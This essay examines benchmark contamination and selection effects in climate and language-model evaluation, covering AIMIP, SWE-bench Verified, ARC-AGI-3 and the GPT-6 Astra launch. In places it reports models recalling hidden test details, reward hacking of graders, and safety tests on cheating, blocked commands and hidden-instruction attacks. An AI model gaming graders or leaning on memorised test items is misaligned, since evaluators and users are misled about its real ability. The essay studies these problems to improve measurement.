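In August 2026 an anonymous referee drew on this disclosure in *Reviewer Comments on “AIMIP Phase 1”* (2026) to ask for a common table of every submission's training, validation, tuning and test periods. The referee also wanted the figures to mark any model for which 2015–2024 was not fully independent, and objected to calling the decade "out-of-sample" for every model. Bretherton's specification already let groups separate such entries by submitting custom versions, trained on other data or a different period, with "-custom" in the model's name. The AIMIP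 paper lists DLESyM under its ordinary name and explains the exception in the text, so readers who look only at the charts will miss it.

### Results inside and outside the training years

Most of the AI models matched the average climate in ERA5 more closely than CM4, the conventional GFDL model used for comparison. *Introducing AIMIP* (Henn 2026) reports that the most accurate ones halved the error in quantities such as near-surface air temperature. But the AI models had trained on ERA5, while CM4's developers had not tuned their model to it. The referee noted that a closer match to ERA5 does not by itself show that a model has better physics or will make better projections. The CM4 run also ended in 2014, so nobody could compare it with the AI models over the test decade.

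Errors in the average climate tended to be larger in the test decade than in the training years, and most of the AI models were too cold. Most also underestimated warming trends to some degree, even in the training years. In another experiment, participants raised the temperature of the whole sea surface by 2 K or 4 K. Based on conventional models, scientists expect land to warm more than the ocean in this case, but the AI models gave widely differing results.

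| Model | Warming in training years | Warming in test years | Land when the ocean is 2 K or 4 K warmer |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralGCM-HRD | Closer to ERA5 | Closer to ERA5 | Warms more than the ocean |
| DLESyM | Closer to ERA5 | Closer to ERA5, but partly exposed | Warms more than the ocean |
| ArchesWeather and ArchesWeatherGen | Closer to ERA5 | Closer to ERA5 | Warms, but no more than the ocean |
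| cBottle | Closer to ERA5 | Too weak | Cools in places |
| ACE2.1 | Too weak | Too weak | Cools in places |
| Monthly Diffusion | Too weak | Too weak | Cools in places |

The three models that warmed too little in the test decade were also the three that implausibly cooled land when the ocean warmed. cBottle is the most instructive of these because it had followed the warming fairly well during training, so anyone who judged it only on those years would have missed the problem. This is good evidence that held-out data are still useful for learned models, even if Pizzochero and Ratti are right that success on such data is mostly accommodation.

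The evidence is limited because there were only a few models, some of them closely related, and ten annual values are too few to measure a trend precisely. The groups also handled the warmer ocean differently. A network needs some value for sea temperature over land, and several groups left that value unchanged while they warmed the ocean around it. This might have caused some of the cooling. It can't be the whole explanation, because the ArchesWeather models used a fixed value without cooling the land, and ACE2.1 cooled the land even though it didn't use one.

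The results give only partial support to the idea that built-in physics makes prediction possible. NeuralGCM, which combines a network with the equations of atmospheric motion, responded to the warmer ocean much as CM4 did, but so did DLESyM, which is made entirely of neural networks. Nobody can say for certain which response is right, since the real ocean has never suddenly warmed by 4 K. There are therefore no observations to test the experiments furthest from the training data, and the same is true of projections for 2100.

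### A rule that rested on trust

Weather data for 2015–2024 were public before the comparison began, and nothing prevented a group from using them. In his specification, Bretherton asked participants "please don't game this". He tried to make cheating less tempting by promising not to be judgmental about the results and saying that AIMIP was "not a beauty contest".

A group could also break the rule without training on any data from the test decade. Each standard run continues through 2024, so developers who look at a complete run see how their model does in that decade. Singh and colleagues, for example, found that averaging four networks at every step made long simulations less biased. A group that made such a choice by judging the whole run, rather than only the years up to 2014, would break the rule, though the finished model would look no different.

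The influence of past work on a model is harder to exclude. The developers of cBottle, ACE2.1 and ArchesWeather all adapted existing models and retrained them on the years AIMIP allowed. Retraining replaces the weights but keeps much of the design. If a group chose that design while looking at data from after 2014, the test years still have some influence on the model, just as conventional climate models inherit choices from their predecessors.

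Outsiders can check some of this because the training code is public. A single ArchesWeather network took a day and a half to train on four specialized chips. Someone could retrain it on the declared years and see whether its scores are about the same as the published ones. This might expose undeclared training data, but it would not show whether the design was chosen by looking at the test decade.

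*Geoscientific Model Development* enforced its rule about code and data. In June 2026 an editor told Henn and colleagues that the review could not continue until they placed their material in permanent archives. The editor rejected their first attempt and accepted a revised version in late July. Although an editor can check whether an archive exists, they cannot check whether a developer looked at the test years.

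AIMIP did not have the independent manager that Ullrich and colleagues wanted. Henn trained ACE2.1 and also ran the evaluation of all the models, then reported that ACE2.1 failed to capture the warming. A company whose customers choose products by their scores would find it harder to publish a result like that.

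## Training, selection and reward: three ways a metric can shape an AI model

The groups in AIMIP could keep their test independent by not using the years after 2014 during development. A language model developer has more to track, because it may report scores on dozens of benchmarks, and each can influence the model in several ways. Training exposure means that the training data include the benchmark's questions, close copies of them or practice on the same task. Selection exposure means that developers used the benchmark's scores to choose among checkpoints, model variants, data mixes or test set-ups. Reward exposure means that the benchmark, its grader or a close imitation supplied the reward in reinforcement learning.

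Researchers have measured fairly well how much training exposure raises scores, and simple arithmetic gives a good estimate of how much selection raises them. The evidence on reward is patchier.

### Copies, paraphrases and practice

Developers can train on a benchmark without intending to. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways this happens. A developer may collect web pages that contain the published questions, collect the public material the questions were built from, or store questions that people sent to an earlier model while testing it and later train on them. *Excess Separability* (2026) adds that word-for-word copies, paraphrases, source documents and online discussions of the benchmark all raise scores, but by different mechanisms and different amounts.

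Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, measured some of these effects in a version of Olmo 3 with 7 billion weights. They split each of three benchmarks in half, trained the model further on one half, and tested it on both. The benchmarks were MuSR (long stories, such as murder mysteries, that take several steps of reasoning to solve), ZebraLogic (logic puzzles of the "who lives in the green house" kind) and MBPP (short Python exercises). In some runs the model trained on exact copies of the questions, and in others on semantic duplicates, which are differently worded items that call for the same solution.

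| Accuracy (%) | MuSR | ZebraLogic | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the extra training | 66.0 | 36.9 | 46.4 |
| Exact copies, practiced half | 87.9 | 48.4 | 63.0 |
| Exact copies, other half | 87.3 | 43.4 | 48.8 |
| Semantic duplicates, practiced half | 85.8 | 39.2 | 55.1 |
| Semantic duplicates, other half | 86.2 | 36.2 | 53.6 |

The MuSR results are the most troubling. The model improved by about 21 points on questions it had never practiced, so a developer who held back half the benchmark as a check would have found nothing wrong. But its accuracy on TrueDetective, another set of detective stories, stayed flat. Spiesberger and colleagues call this pattern shallow generalization, meaning that the model improves on the whole benchmark but not on related ones. The evidence for a lack of improvement on related benchmarks is weak, because the model started barely above chance on TrueDetective.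 The model also learned from worked answers by Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model, and a better teacher produced larger gains, so some of the improvement may have come from the quality of the teaching.

Paraphrases hardly helped on ZebraLogic, and one heavier kind of rewriting lowered accuracy by almost 9 points, so no single discount would suit all three benchmarks.

Those runs used concentrated doses. To find a more natural dose, the team searched Olmo 3's training data and estimated that about 4 in every 10,000 examples duplicate any given MBPP question. They then built a training set of 10,000 examples that included four duplicates of each of 125 MuSR questions, and a clean set with no duplicates. After ten passes through the data, the exposed versions of Olmo 3 and two of Alibaba's Qwen models beat the clean versions by 10 to 11 points on the other 125 questions. But although the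 rate for each question matched the estimate, the duplicates together made up 5 percent of the training set. Olmo's exposed model also had no lead after five passes, and part of its later lead came from the clean model getting worse.

*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports a similar figure. It compares one copy of a Qwen model trained on 15,000 clean examples with another trained on 10,000 clean examples plus three full repetitions of six benchmarks. The second copy averaged 10.8 points higher on those benchmarks. On a 2025 mathematics competition, the score rose from 22 to 40 percent, which is still low for a model that had trained on the questions three times. A third copy, trained on 1.2 million clean examples, beat both, averaging 61 percent to the second copy's 53.

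The benefit of seeing test questions during pretraining, when the model reads far more text, may fade. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers added benchmark questions to pretraining data. The benefit grew with model size and the number of repetitions, while long training on a lot of fresh text reduced or even reversed it. A developer who finds a test question in its data would therefore also want to know how often and how early it appeared.

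Training on similar tasks can raise a model's benchmark score even when the training data contains no copies of the test questions. On the website Chatbot Arena, people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which models were trained on mixtures with different shares of Arena data, then tested on ArenaHard, a benchmark drawn from the same kind of conversation. As the share rose from zero to 70 percent, the win rate rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent.

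Training on typical user requests is a sensible way to build an assistant, and few people would call it cheating, but it still distorts comparisons between models. Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo, Florian Dorner and Moritz Hardt argued in 2024 that one family of models may look better than another merely because its developers trained it more on the tested task. They proposed training every model on the same task data before comparing them. This works only for models whose weights researchers can retrain, which excludes most of the leading ones.

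### What a text search misses

Developers usually look for test questions in their training data by searching for shared text. OpenAI searched for matching runs of 13 words for GPT-3 and matching strings of 50 characters for GPT-4. The results are hard to compare because, as *Excess Separability* points out, searches use different match lengths and clean up the text differently beforehand.

The larger problem is that the searches miss many duplicates. One MBPP exercise is to write a function that turns a list of lists into a single list. Olmo 3's data contain a program that does this with different variable names and a different method. Spiesberger and colleagues ran several published checks on duplicates they had confirmed. The best single check removed 6.5 percent of the duplicates for CodeForces, a collection of competitive programming problems. All the checks together removed 10.9 percent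 for CodeForces and 0.6 percent for MBPP.

The same search found at least one duplicate for every MBPP exercise and for 76 percent of the CodeForces problems. However, it also counted as duplicates items that pose a more general version of the task or supply the key idea. Every decent collection of Python code has a function that flattens lists, for example, and it would be strange to exclude such code from a programming model's training data. For simple exercises, contamination is therefore hard to separate from learning to program, and a developer's report that "100 percent of test items have duplicates" would be true but not very informative.

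Outsiders have less evidence about whether a model trained on a benchmark. If the model assigns a higher probability to the benchmark's questions in their published order than in shuffled orders, it has very likely trained on the file. But *Excess Separability* notes that this test can't detect training on paraphrases or on questions that appeared separately. Some benchmark authors add a canary string, a unique piece of text that developers can search for and filter out, but Zhang and colleagues point out that people often copy the questions without it. Comparing a model's results on older and newer problems can reveal more. After OpenAI had reported GPT-4's CodeForces result as free of contamination, the model solved ten out of ten CodeForces problems from before 2021 and none of a set of more recent ones.

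A developer can search its own data for exact copies with little computation, but it may have to estimate the number of paraphrases. Spiesberger and colleagues needed two days on eight specialized chips to convert 260 gigabytes of text, only 1 percent of Olmo 3's pretraining data, into a searchable form. The practice datasets should be the easiest to list, because somebody at the company chose to make or buy them.

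### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming tasks taken from bug reports in 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives the bug report and the code from before the fix, and it solves the task if its own fix passes tests it cannot see. OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024 after experts had screened the tasks, and developers came to report scores on it routinely when releasing new models.

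OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that one of the company's models had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4 percent of the tasks. Some tests required a function name that the bug report never mentioned. Others checked for fixes for bugs that the report did not describe.

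If the roughly 82 tasks that the audit found faulty were all impossible to solve fairly, a model with no inside knowledge could solve at most about 418 of the 500, or 83.6 percent. The best score at the time was 80.9 percent. The true maximum could be lower, because nobody audited the other 362 tasks, or higher, because some of the faulty tasks may only be very hard. Still, a score in the nineties would be at least as much a reason to suspect inside knowledge as to credit the model's ability.

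OpenAI also checked whether models had seen the tasks in training. GPT-5 questioned three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each task for up to 15 turns, trying different prompts to draw out what they remembered. All three could reproduce details of some tasks or their official solutions. Gemini 3 Flash gave the exact code change from only a task's identification number. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its reasoning on one of them, it recalled from the release notes of Django, a popular web framework, that a particular parameter was added in version 4.1. The hidden tests required that parameter, but the bug report did not specify it.

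This is good evidence of exposure, but it doesn't show how many points the exposure added to the score. GPT-5 had access to the official solutions when it asked its questions, so OpenAI used a second model to check that the questions had not given too much away. Remembering Django's release notes also makes someone a better Django programmer, though it makes their result on a test of general skill misleading.

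OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, in which the same method found fewer and milder cases. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own tests of AI models, now labels the older benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

### The best of twenty

Using a metric in training changes the model. When developers use it to choose among candidate models, the published score can rise even if all the candidates are equally good, because developers tend to choose one that scored well by chance.

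Suppose a model answers 70 percent of some large class of questions correctly, and a benchmark contains 500 of them. The score will vary depending on which questions happen to be in the benchmark. Its standard error, the typical size of that variation, is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 500) = 0.0205, or 2.05 points.

Suppose a developer has 20 candidates, each with a true accuracy of 70 percent, and chance affects each score independently. The scores will follow a bell curve around 70 percent. The highest of 20 draws from a bell curve is on average 1.87 standard errors above the middle. With a standard error of 2.05 percentage points, that is 3.8 points, so a developer who publishes the highest score will report about 73.8 percent for a model whose true accuracy is 70 percent.

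Candidates from one training run share much of their luck on a benchmark. Two checkpoints saved a day apart get mostly the same questions right and wrong, so a benchmark that happens to suit one also suits the other. This shared luck moves all the candidates' scores up or down together, so it doesn't affect which one the developer chooses. With two unrelated models at 70 percent accuracy, one would be right and the other wrong on 210 of the 500 questions. If that happens on only 40 questions for two checkpoints, each checkpoint's separate luck has a standard error of 0.89 points instead of 2.05.

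| Candidates | Highest draw, in standard errors | Inflation, unrelated candidates | Inflation, pairs disagree on 40 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.2 points | 0.5 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.4 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 3.8 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.1 | 2.2 |

The inflation from picking the highest-scoring candidate grows slowly with the number of candidates and shrinks quickly with the number of questions. On a competition exam with 30 problems, the best of 20 unrelated candidates would score about 15 points too high. With 5,000 questions, the excess would be 1.2 points.

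Candidates also differ in real quality, so choosing by score tends to pick a better model. If true accuracy and luck each vary with a standard deviation of 2.05 points, the top scorer of 20 will appear 5.4 points better than the average candidate, and about half of that gap is real. It would be silly to ask companies to stop selecting, since selection improves the model even as it inflates the score. They could choose with one set of questions and publish the score from another. IPSL's choice of a lead run after looking at the historical record raises the same issue in climate modeling.

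A developer that records how many candidate models it tested and how often they disagreed can know its selection exposure almost exactly, since its own computers ran every test. Informal choices, such as an engineer abandoning an approach after glancing at a chart of scores, are harder to count.

### Private variants on a public leaderboard

Singh and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena let a few companies do this kind of selection privately, by testing many variants and publishing only the best result. Their paper, *The Leaderboard Illusion*, draws on 2 million votes and covers 243 models from 42 providers. They counted 27 private variants from Meta in a single month before it released Llama 4. Chatbot Arena also did not guarantee that the version on its leaderboard was the one customers could use.

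In a simulation, testing ten variants and keeping the best raised the expected score by about 100 points. On the Arena's scale, a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64 percent of votes against the lower-scoring model. As in the calculation above, the share of such a gain that is inflation depends on how much the variants truly differ.

Several of the paper's authors work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, and they disclose this. Cohere also tested private variants for the study. The paper's main request was that the site permanently publish every score, including those of private variants. A reader who could see all 27 scores could estimate the inflation.

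### Using the same test again and again

The best-of-20 calculation assumes that the developer prepares all the candidates first and looks at the scores once. Real developers check the scores, change something and check again. In theory this can do much more damage, because each score contains information about the answers.

In 2015, Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt analyzed a trick that can raise a benchmark score without any knowledge of the answers. Suppose someone submits 100 sets of random answers to a benchmark with 500 yes-or-no questions. Keeping the best set would yield a score of about 56 percent. They can get about 60 percent by taking the sets that scored above half (50 or so) and, for each question, giving the answer most of those sets gave. With 500 submissions, this second method gets about 71 percent, while the best single set would still score under 57. On new questions, either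 method would score about 50 percent.

Blum and Hardt proposed a leaderboard called the Ladder. It shows a new score only if that score beats the contestant's previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best, so random submissions reveal almost nothing. The possible error grows very slowly with the number of submissions, but it also shrinks slowly with the number of questions, so the mathematical guarantee is of little use for a benchmark of only 500 questions.

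Cynthia Dwork and colleagues addressed the same problem in *The reusable holdout*, a 2015 paper in *Science*. In one of their simulations the labels were random, yet an analyst who used the test data to pick 500 variables out of 10,000 reached an apparent accuracy of over 63 percent. Their remedy compares each result on the test data with the result on the training data. The analyst sees only the training result if the two are close, and the test result with a little random noise added if they differ. This lets the analyst learn when a model has overfitted while revealing little else about the test data.

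Reusing test sets has done less harm in practice than the theory allows. In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues built new test sets for two image-recognition benchmarks that researchers had reused for years. On the larger one, ImageNet, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points. But the ranking of models hardly changed, and each point gained on the old test corresponded to more than a point on the new one. If researchers had been fitting their models to the old test, the newest models should have lost the most. Recht's team concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder. Another 2019 study, led by Rebecca Roelofs, compared public and final rankings in more than a hundred machine-learning contests and found little sign of substantial overfitting.

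One likely reason, given in the table above, is that people compare similar models, which make similar mistakes. Also, nobody was submitting random answers. But the two image benchmarks had at least 10,000 test images each, and the studies predate modern language models. I expect reuse to matter more when a benchmark has a few hundred questions and a company can test a thousand checkpoints.

### One model, two scores on ARC-AGI-3

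ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. The player must work out the rules and the goal by experimenting, and scores higher by using fewer moves. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent with one test set-up and 70.3 percent with another, according to Faisal (2026) in *ARC Prize 2026*.

The two set-ups differ in what the model can remember. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, describes both in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In the standard set-up, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. In the adapted one, it also keeps its hidden reasoning between requests, and software condenses the conversation when it gets long. The previous model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7 percent in the standard set-up and 99.9 percent in the adapted one. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", it scored 96.7 percent in the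 adapted set-up.

The adapted set-up changes what is being tested, from a model with a notepad to a model with the memory features its maker sells. It leaves the model's weights alone, so it involves no training or reward exposure. Whether it involves selection exposure depends on why someone chose it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that in July 2026 staff were puzzled by the low score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. With the two memory settings turned on, the score rose from 7.8 to 38.3 percent. The benchmark score prompted that choice, so it counts as selection exposure. The exposure is mild because the settings already existed for other purposes, and picking the luckier of two set-ups could not plausibly add 30 points.

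François Chollet, who created the benchmark, responded with a sensible distinction. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes him as ruling out set-ups "custom-made to solve the benchmark" but accepting general settings that every customer can use, provided the company reports them along with the cost. ARC Prize now runs both set-ups itself. The adapted one was already an established second condition when GPT-6.2 came out, so nobody had to pick it for that model. GPT-6's 99.9 percent still involves a little selection, because it is the best score from six effort settings, the lowest of which scored 96.7 percent.

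The choice of set-up can reverse a ranking. Faisal reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard set-up with 81.2 percent, well ahead of GPT-6.2. In ARC Prize's summary table, which does not name the set-up, GPT-6.2 leads 100 to 97.7.

Neither score shows whether a developer trained its model on similar games. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that ARC Prize reports top scores only on unpublished tasks, to reduce contamination and overfitting. This protects the particular games, but a company could still build hundreds of similar ones. One contestant in this year's ARC Prize competition disclosed more. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) states that the system learned during the test only through its context and its own files, and that no weights were trained on the test games. It also discloses that one chosen entry in each track used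 weights from reinforcement learning.

### When the benchmark supplies the reward

If the reward in reinforcement learning comes from a benchmark's own grading program, the model learns to satisfy that program, including its mistakes. For example, SWE-bench Verified has faulty tests that require function names the task descriptions don't mention. Rewarding a model for passing these tests would encourage it to learn those names, which are useless anywhere else.

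Olmo 3 had reward exposure by accident. Spiesberger and colleagues found exact copies of at least 49.5 percent of ZebraLogic's test puzzles in the reinforcement learning data for one version of the model. The Olmo team reported ZebraLogic scores as results. The team has since fixed the error, which outsiders could find only because the institute publishes its data.

Experiments have produced mixed results on how far rewarded skills transfer to other tasks. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Tianzhe Chu and colleagues (2025) trained a model to navigate using compass directions, then tested it with "left" and "right". Reinforcement learning raised its accuracy on the unfamiliar version from 80.8 to 91.8 percent, while training on worked examples lowered it to 1.3 percent. In a card game, the team tested the model after changing the value of the face cards. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy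 under the new rules by 3.5 points, and training on worked examples lowered it by 8.1. Reinforcement learning had taught the model something beyond the rewarded task, but the new tasks were similar to the old ones.

A second experiment gives stronger reason to doubt that a rising score means new skill. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Rulin Shao and colleagues used reinforcement learning on a Qwen mathematics model. Rewarding correct answers raised its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, by 29.1 points, while rewarding answers at random raised it by 21.4. A random reward contains no information about mathematics, so most of the improvement must have come from abilities or habits the model already had. Random rewards rarely helped models from other families. Mingqi Wu and colleagues found that the same Qwen model could complete more than half of the MATH-500 problems word for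 word after seeing the first 60 percent of the text. Earlier training on these problems may have made the reward look more effective than it was.

Developers can also reward a model using an imitation of the real grader, such as a second model trained to predict which answers people prefer. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied this at OpenAI in 2022, with a large model standing in for human judges and smaller models imitating it. As training went on, the imitation's grades kept rising even after the large model's grades had peaked and begun to fall. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz suspects something similar in GPT-6.2 Astra. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), he finds it very good at pursuing whatever an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This is one user's impression and does not establish how OpenAI trained the model.

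These experiments used small models and a handful of tasks, so they don't show how much to discount a frontier model's score. The developer is in a better position to judge, because it has a list of the tasks and graders it used for reinforcement learning. Entries that merely resemble a benchmark are harder to assess. For example, a company that buys a thousand programming tasks with hidden tests may not know whether the supplier modeled them on SWE-bench unless it asks.

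### Practice that builds ability

In the MBPP experiment, training on semantic duplicates (varied versions of the exercises) apparently taught the model some Python, since it also raised accuracy on HumanEval, a separate set of Python exercises, from 55.3 to 67.0 percent. That gain was larger than the one on MBPP itself. Training on exact copies of MBPP lowered the HumanEval score to 49.2 percent, so the model apparently learned mostly the MBPP exercises themselves.

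Spiesberger and colleagues raise a broader objection to their own project. Developers may now want to train a model on every common task, so that little remains unfamiliar, rather than build one that copes with unfamiliar tasks. A customer who needs bugs fixed in Django loses nothing if the model practiced on Django bugs. The reply is that the developer should then describe the score as performance on practiced tasks, and that good results on these may not carry over to new ones.

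Measurement can partly settle which description fits. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend that developers publish, next to each benchmark score they cite, a score on a second benchmark from the same field, chosen so that the model scores well above chance on it. If practicing for the first benchmark has raised both scores, it has probably built some ability, provided the developer did not also practice for the second.

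## What AI developers report now

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues reviewed the leading models of 30 developers and found that only nine came with enough information for outsiders to judge whether the model had trained on the questions used to test it. Developers now publish much longer documents about their models. OpenAI and Anthropic disclose some exposure to test material, mostly for particular tests. But the main reporting standards cover this exposure only in part, and no major AI law requires developers to disclose it.

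### The count in 2024

Benchmark designers used to supply both the training data and the test data, and kept them separate. Now a developer gathers its own training data, usually in private, and someone else writes the test, so only the developer can compare the two directly. Zhang's team argued that developers should report the overlap for every public benchmark they cite, just as readers expect statisticians to give confidence intervals. A developer could also release its training data and let others check for overlap.

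The researchers gave each developer a score of 1 or 0. They took the developer's latest flagship model with published benchmark results and searched its papers, reports and web pages for words such as "contamination" and "overlap". A developer scored 1 if its training data were public, or if it gave specific overlap figures for the benchmarks it cited and explained how it had calculated them. The researchers then wrote to every developer that had scored 0 and invited it to object or supply more information. Nine developers eventually scored 1, three of them after this contact.

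Four of the nine had released their data, and the other five were OpenAI, Meta, Alibaba, Writer and Apple. Apple had removed test questions from its data beforehand, which the researchers accepted as an implied overlap of zero. Google scored 0 because it gave too little detail about its method for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Anthropic, xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek scored 0 because they had published no analysis for the models under review.

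The standard for passing was low, since the team did not judge how good each method was. OpenAI passed for GPT-4 by searching for matching 50-character strings. The company said it had not explicitly checked the much smaller dataset it used for later training on human feedback. Zhang's team noted that developers often fail to say which stages of training their figures cover, and that they may not track this well internally either.

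Even a carefully measured overlap figure can be hard to interpret. A match between the training data and a law school admission test may be a leaked question or just a stock phrase such as "Which one of the following could be". The researchers tried to get developers to use the same benchmarks and software so that their figures would be comparable. Writer, Meta and Cohere showed interest, but few others did, which the team attributed to a lack of incentives for transparency.

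The score also covered only training exposure. A developer could earn its point while using the same benchmark to choose the final checkpoint.

### What newer reporting standards ask

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, June 2026) combined public records of about 102,000 results, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. It found that 96.5 percent of entries lacked at least one basic detail needed to rerun the test, usually the limit on answer length or the temperature, a setting that controls how random the answers are. For 180 combinations of model and benchmark, both the developer and an outsider had reported results. The outsiders' entries contained 16.6 percent of the basic details on average, and the developers' contained none.

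The audit's best-known figure is that the median benchmark had only three of the 28 documentation fields the team looked for, or 10.7 percent. This is probably the audit's weakest figure, because many of those fields come from summary cards that another project generates automatically, and only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a card. The median benchmark therefore had no card, and its score may be low partly because nobody had processed its documentation yet.

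For 98.2 percent of the combinations of model and benchmark, only one party had reported results, so readers can seldom compare a developer's figure with anyone else's. When several organizations reported the same metric for the same model, their results differed by more than the audit's 5 percent threshold in 94 of 181 cases. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, one source gave Alibaba's QwQ-32B a score of 76.4 and another gave it 12.0. A gap that large is more likely to come from the test set-up, or from how the software read the model's answers, than from exposure. It would be much larger than any correction for exposure, so readers need the basic test settings as well.

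Reuel and colleagues also compiled a checklist from 52 papers on good evaluation practice. One item covers checks for earlier exposure to the benchmark's content "or close variants". Others cover how evaluators separated tuning data from test data, and whether they ran the test on earlier versions of the model without reporting the results. The checklist therefore covers training exposure and part of selection exposure, but it has no item on whether the benchmark or its grader supplied a reward in training.

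The database omits most of this. The team included only items that published documents are likely to contain, because evaluators have rarely adopted forms they must fill in by hand. A benchmark's card can carry a general warning about contamination, and an entry can show whether the questions came from a dataset's training, validation or test portion, but no field records whether a particular model had trained on those questions. Similarly, the CMIP7 record has detailed fields for a climate model's grid but none for its tuning.

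In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a stricter standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. They consulted 23 experts, some from AI companies, and settled on 28 criteria. A report earns a full point, half a point or nothing on each. It should give the number of test questions, the number of runs and the exact model versions tested. If the developer tested only an earlier version, the report should estimate how the released model's abilities differ. Developers can withhold dangerous details if they show them to an independent body and publish its confirmation.

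None of the standard's 28 criteria covers contamination or reward. One of its example answers describes an AI grader trained on 2,847 graded answers and states that these included no questions from the current test. The standard does not require the same assurance about the model being tested.

This omission may matter less for weapons tests than for ordinary benchmarks. A developer usually hopes for a low score on a weapons test, and leaked questions would tend to raise it, making the model look more dangerous than it is. But exposure can also lower the score, because a model trained to refuse questions like those on the test may score badly while keeping the knowledge. STREAM partly addresses this problem by having developers state which safeguards were active during testing.

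The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on 100 indicators, one of which covers train-test overlap. The average company scored about 40 points, down from 58 in 2024. The index had changed both its indicators and its list of companies, so the drop does not by itself show that companies became more secretive.

It is harder to audit whether AI developers disclosed how they selected their results than whether they released code or data. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 AI systems that carry out scientific research. Of these, 83 percent had public code, but only 38 percent came with the random seeds or records needed to reproduce a run. Two people classifying the same systems agreed less often on whether the creators had disclosed how they selected results than on whether the code and other materials were public. A yes-or-no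 question about selection might therefore get inconsistent answers even from people acting in good faith.

### The scores at the GPT-6 Astra launch

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026. The launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports scores of 98 percent on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3 and 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of hacking ability.

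Some of the numbers in the post soon changed. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) quotes two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, on "benchmaxxing", or rerunning evaluations under different conditions to get the highest score. Both also coauthored *Evaluation Cards*. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the checkpoint, the software around the model and the particular run. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that two scores for Anthropic's models also went up, so not every edit favored Astra.

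None of this proves that OpenAI picked the best of several runs, and a company may have good reason to correct a score. On September 22, for instance, OpenAI revised Astra's results on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, because of a misconfigured test, and recorded the change in a public log. But OpenAI's explanation shows why readers need to know the number of runs, since picking the best run inflates a score just as picking the best checkpoint does.

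Reuel and Hardy also complained that OpenAI had given "barely any details" about its internal benchmark for hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact. They could not even find the number of questions, which is one of the first things STREAM requires. Without that number, a reader cannot calculate how much of a difference between two models might be due to chance.

The ExploitBench score came with a more useful comparison, a second score on a version of the benchmark rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities. The score fell from 100 to 39 percent on that version, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a technology company's commentary based on OpenAI's figures. The model may have remembered some of the old security flaws, since descriptions of them are common on the web. The new flaws may also be harder to exploit. The two scores aren't enough to distinguish these explanations,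 but a reader who sees both won't mistake the 100 percent for the model's success rate on flaws nobody has described.

### Exposure in the Astra safety tests

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a very short section on training data. It says that the data were diverse and that OpenAI filtered them, partly to reduce personal information, but it does not mention benchmarks. OpenAI is much more specific about some of its safety tests, which compare Astra with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

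| Safety test | What OpenAI discloses about exposure | Failures, GPT-5.6 Sol | Failures, Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting a blocked command | Built after Astra's training and not used in it | 5% | 0% |
| Respecting warnings | Built after Astra's training | 64% | 19% |
| Leaving a planted target alone | No training tasks aimed at this test, but training penalized cheating on other tasks | 55.4% | 0% |
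| Resisting fixed jailbreak prompts | Half the prompts came from an attacker that supplied no training data | Not compared here | Not compared here |
| Resisting hidden instructions | Training and testing both used OpenAI's GPT-Red system | 3.77% | 0.21% |

The first two tests have the clearest disclosures. They did not yet exist when OpenAI trained Astra, so the company could not have trained the model on them. It could still have used similar situations, and it describes teaching Astra common sense for working with tools. Safety training is meant to do this, and a new test is a fair way to check whether that training generalizes.

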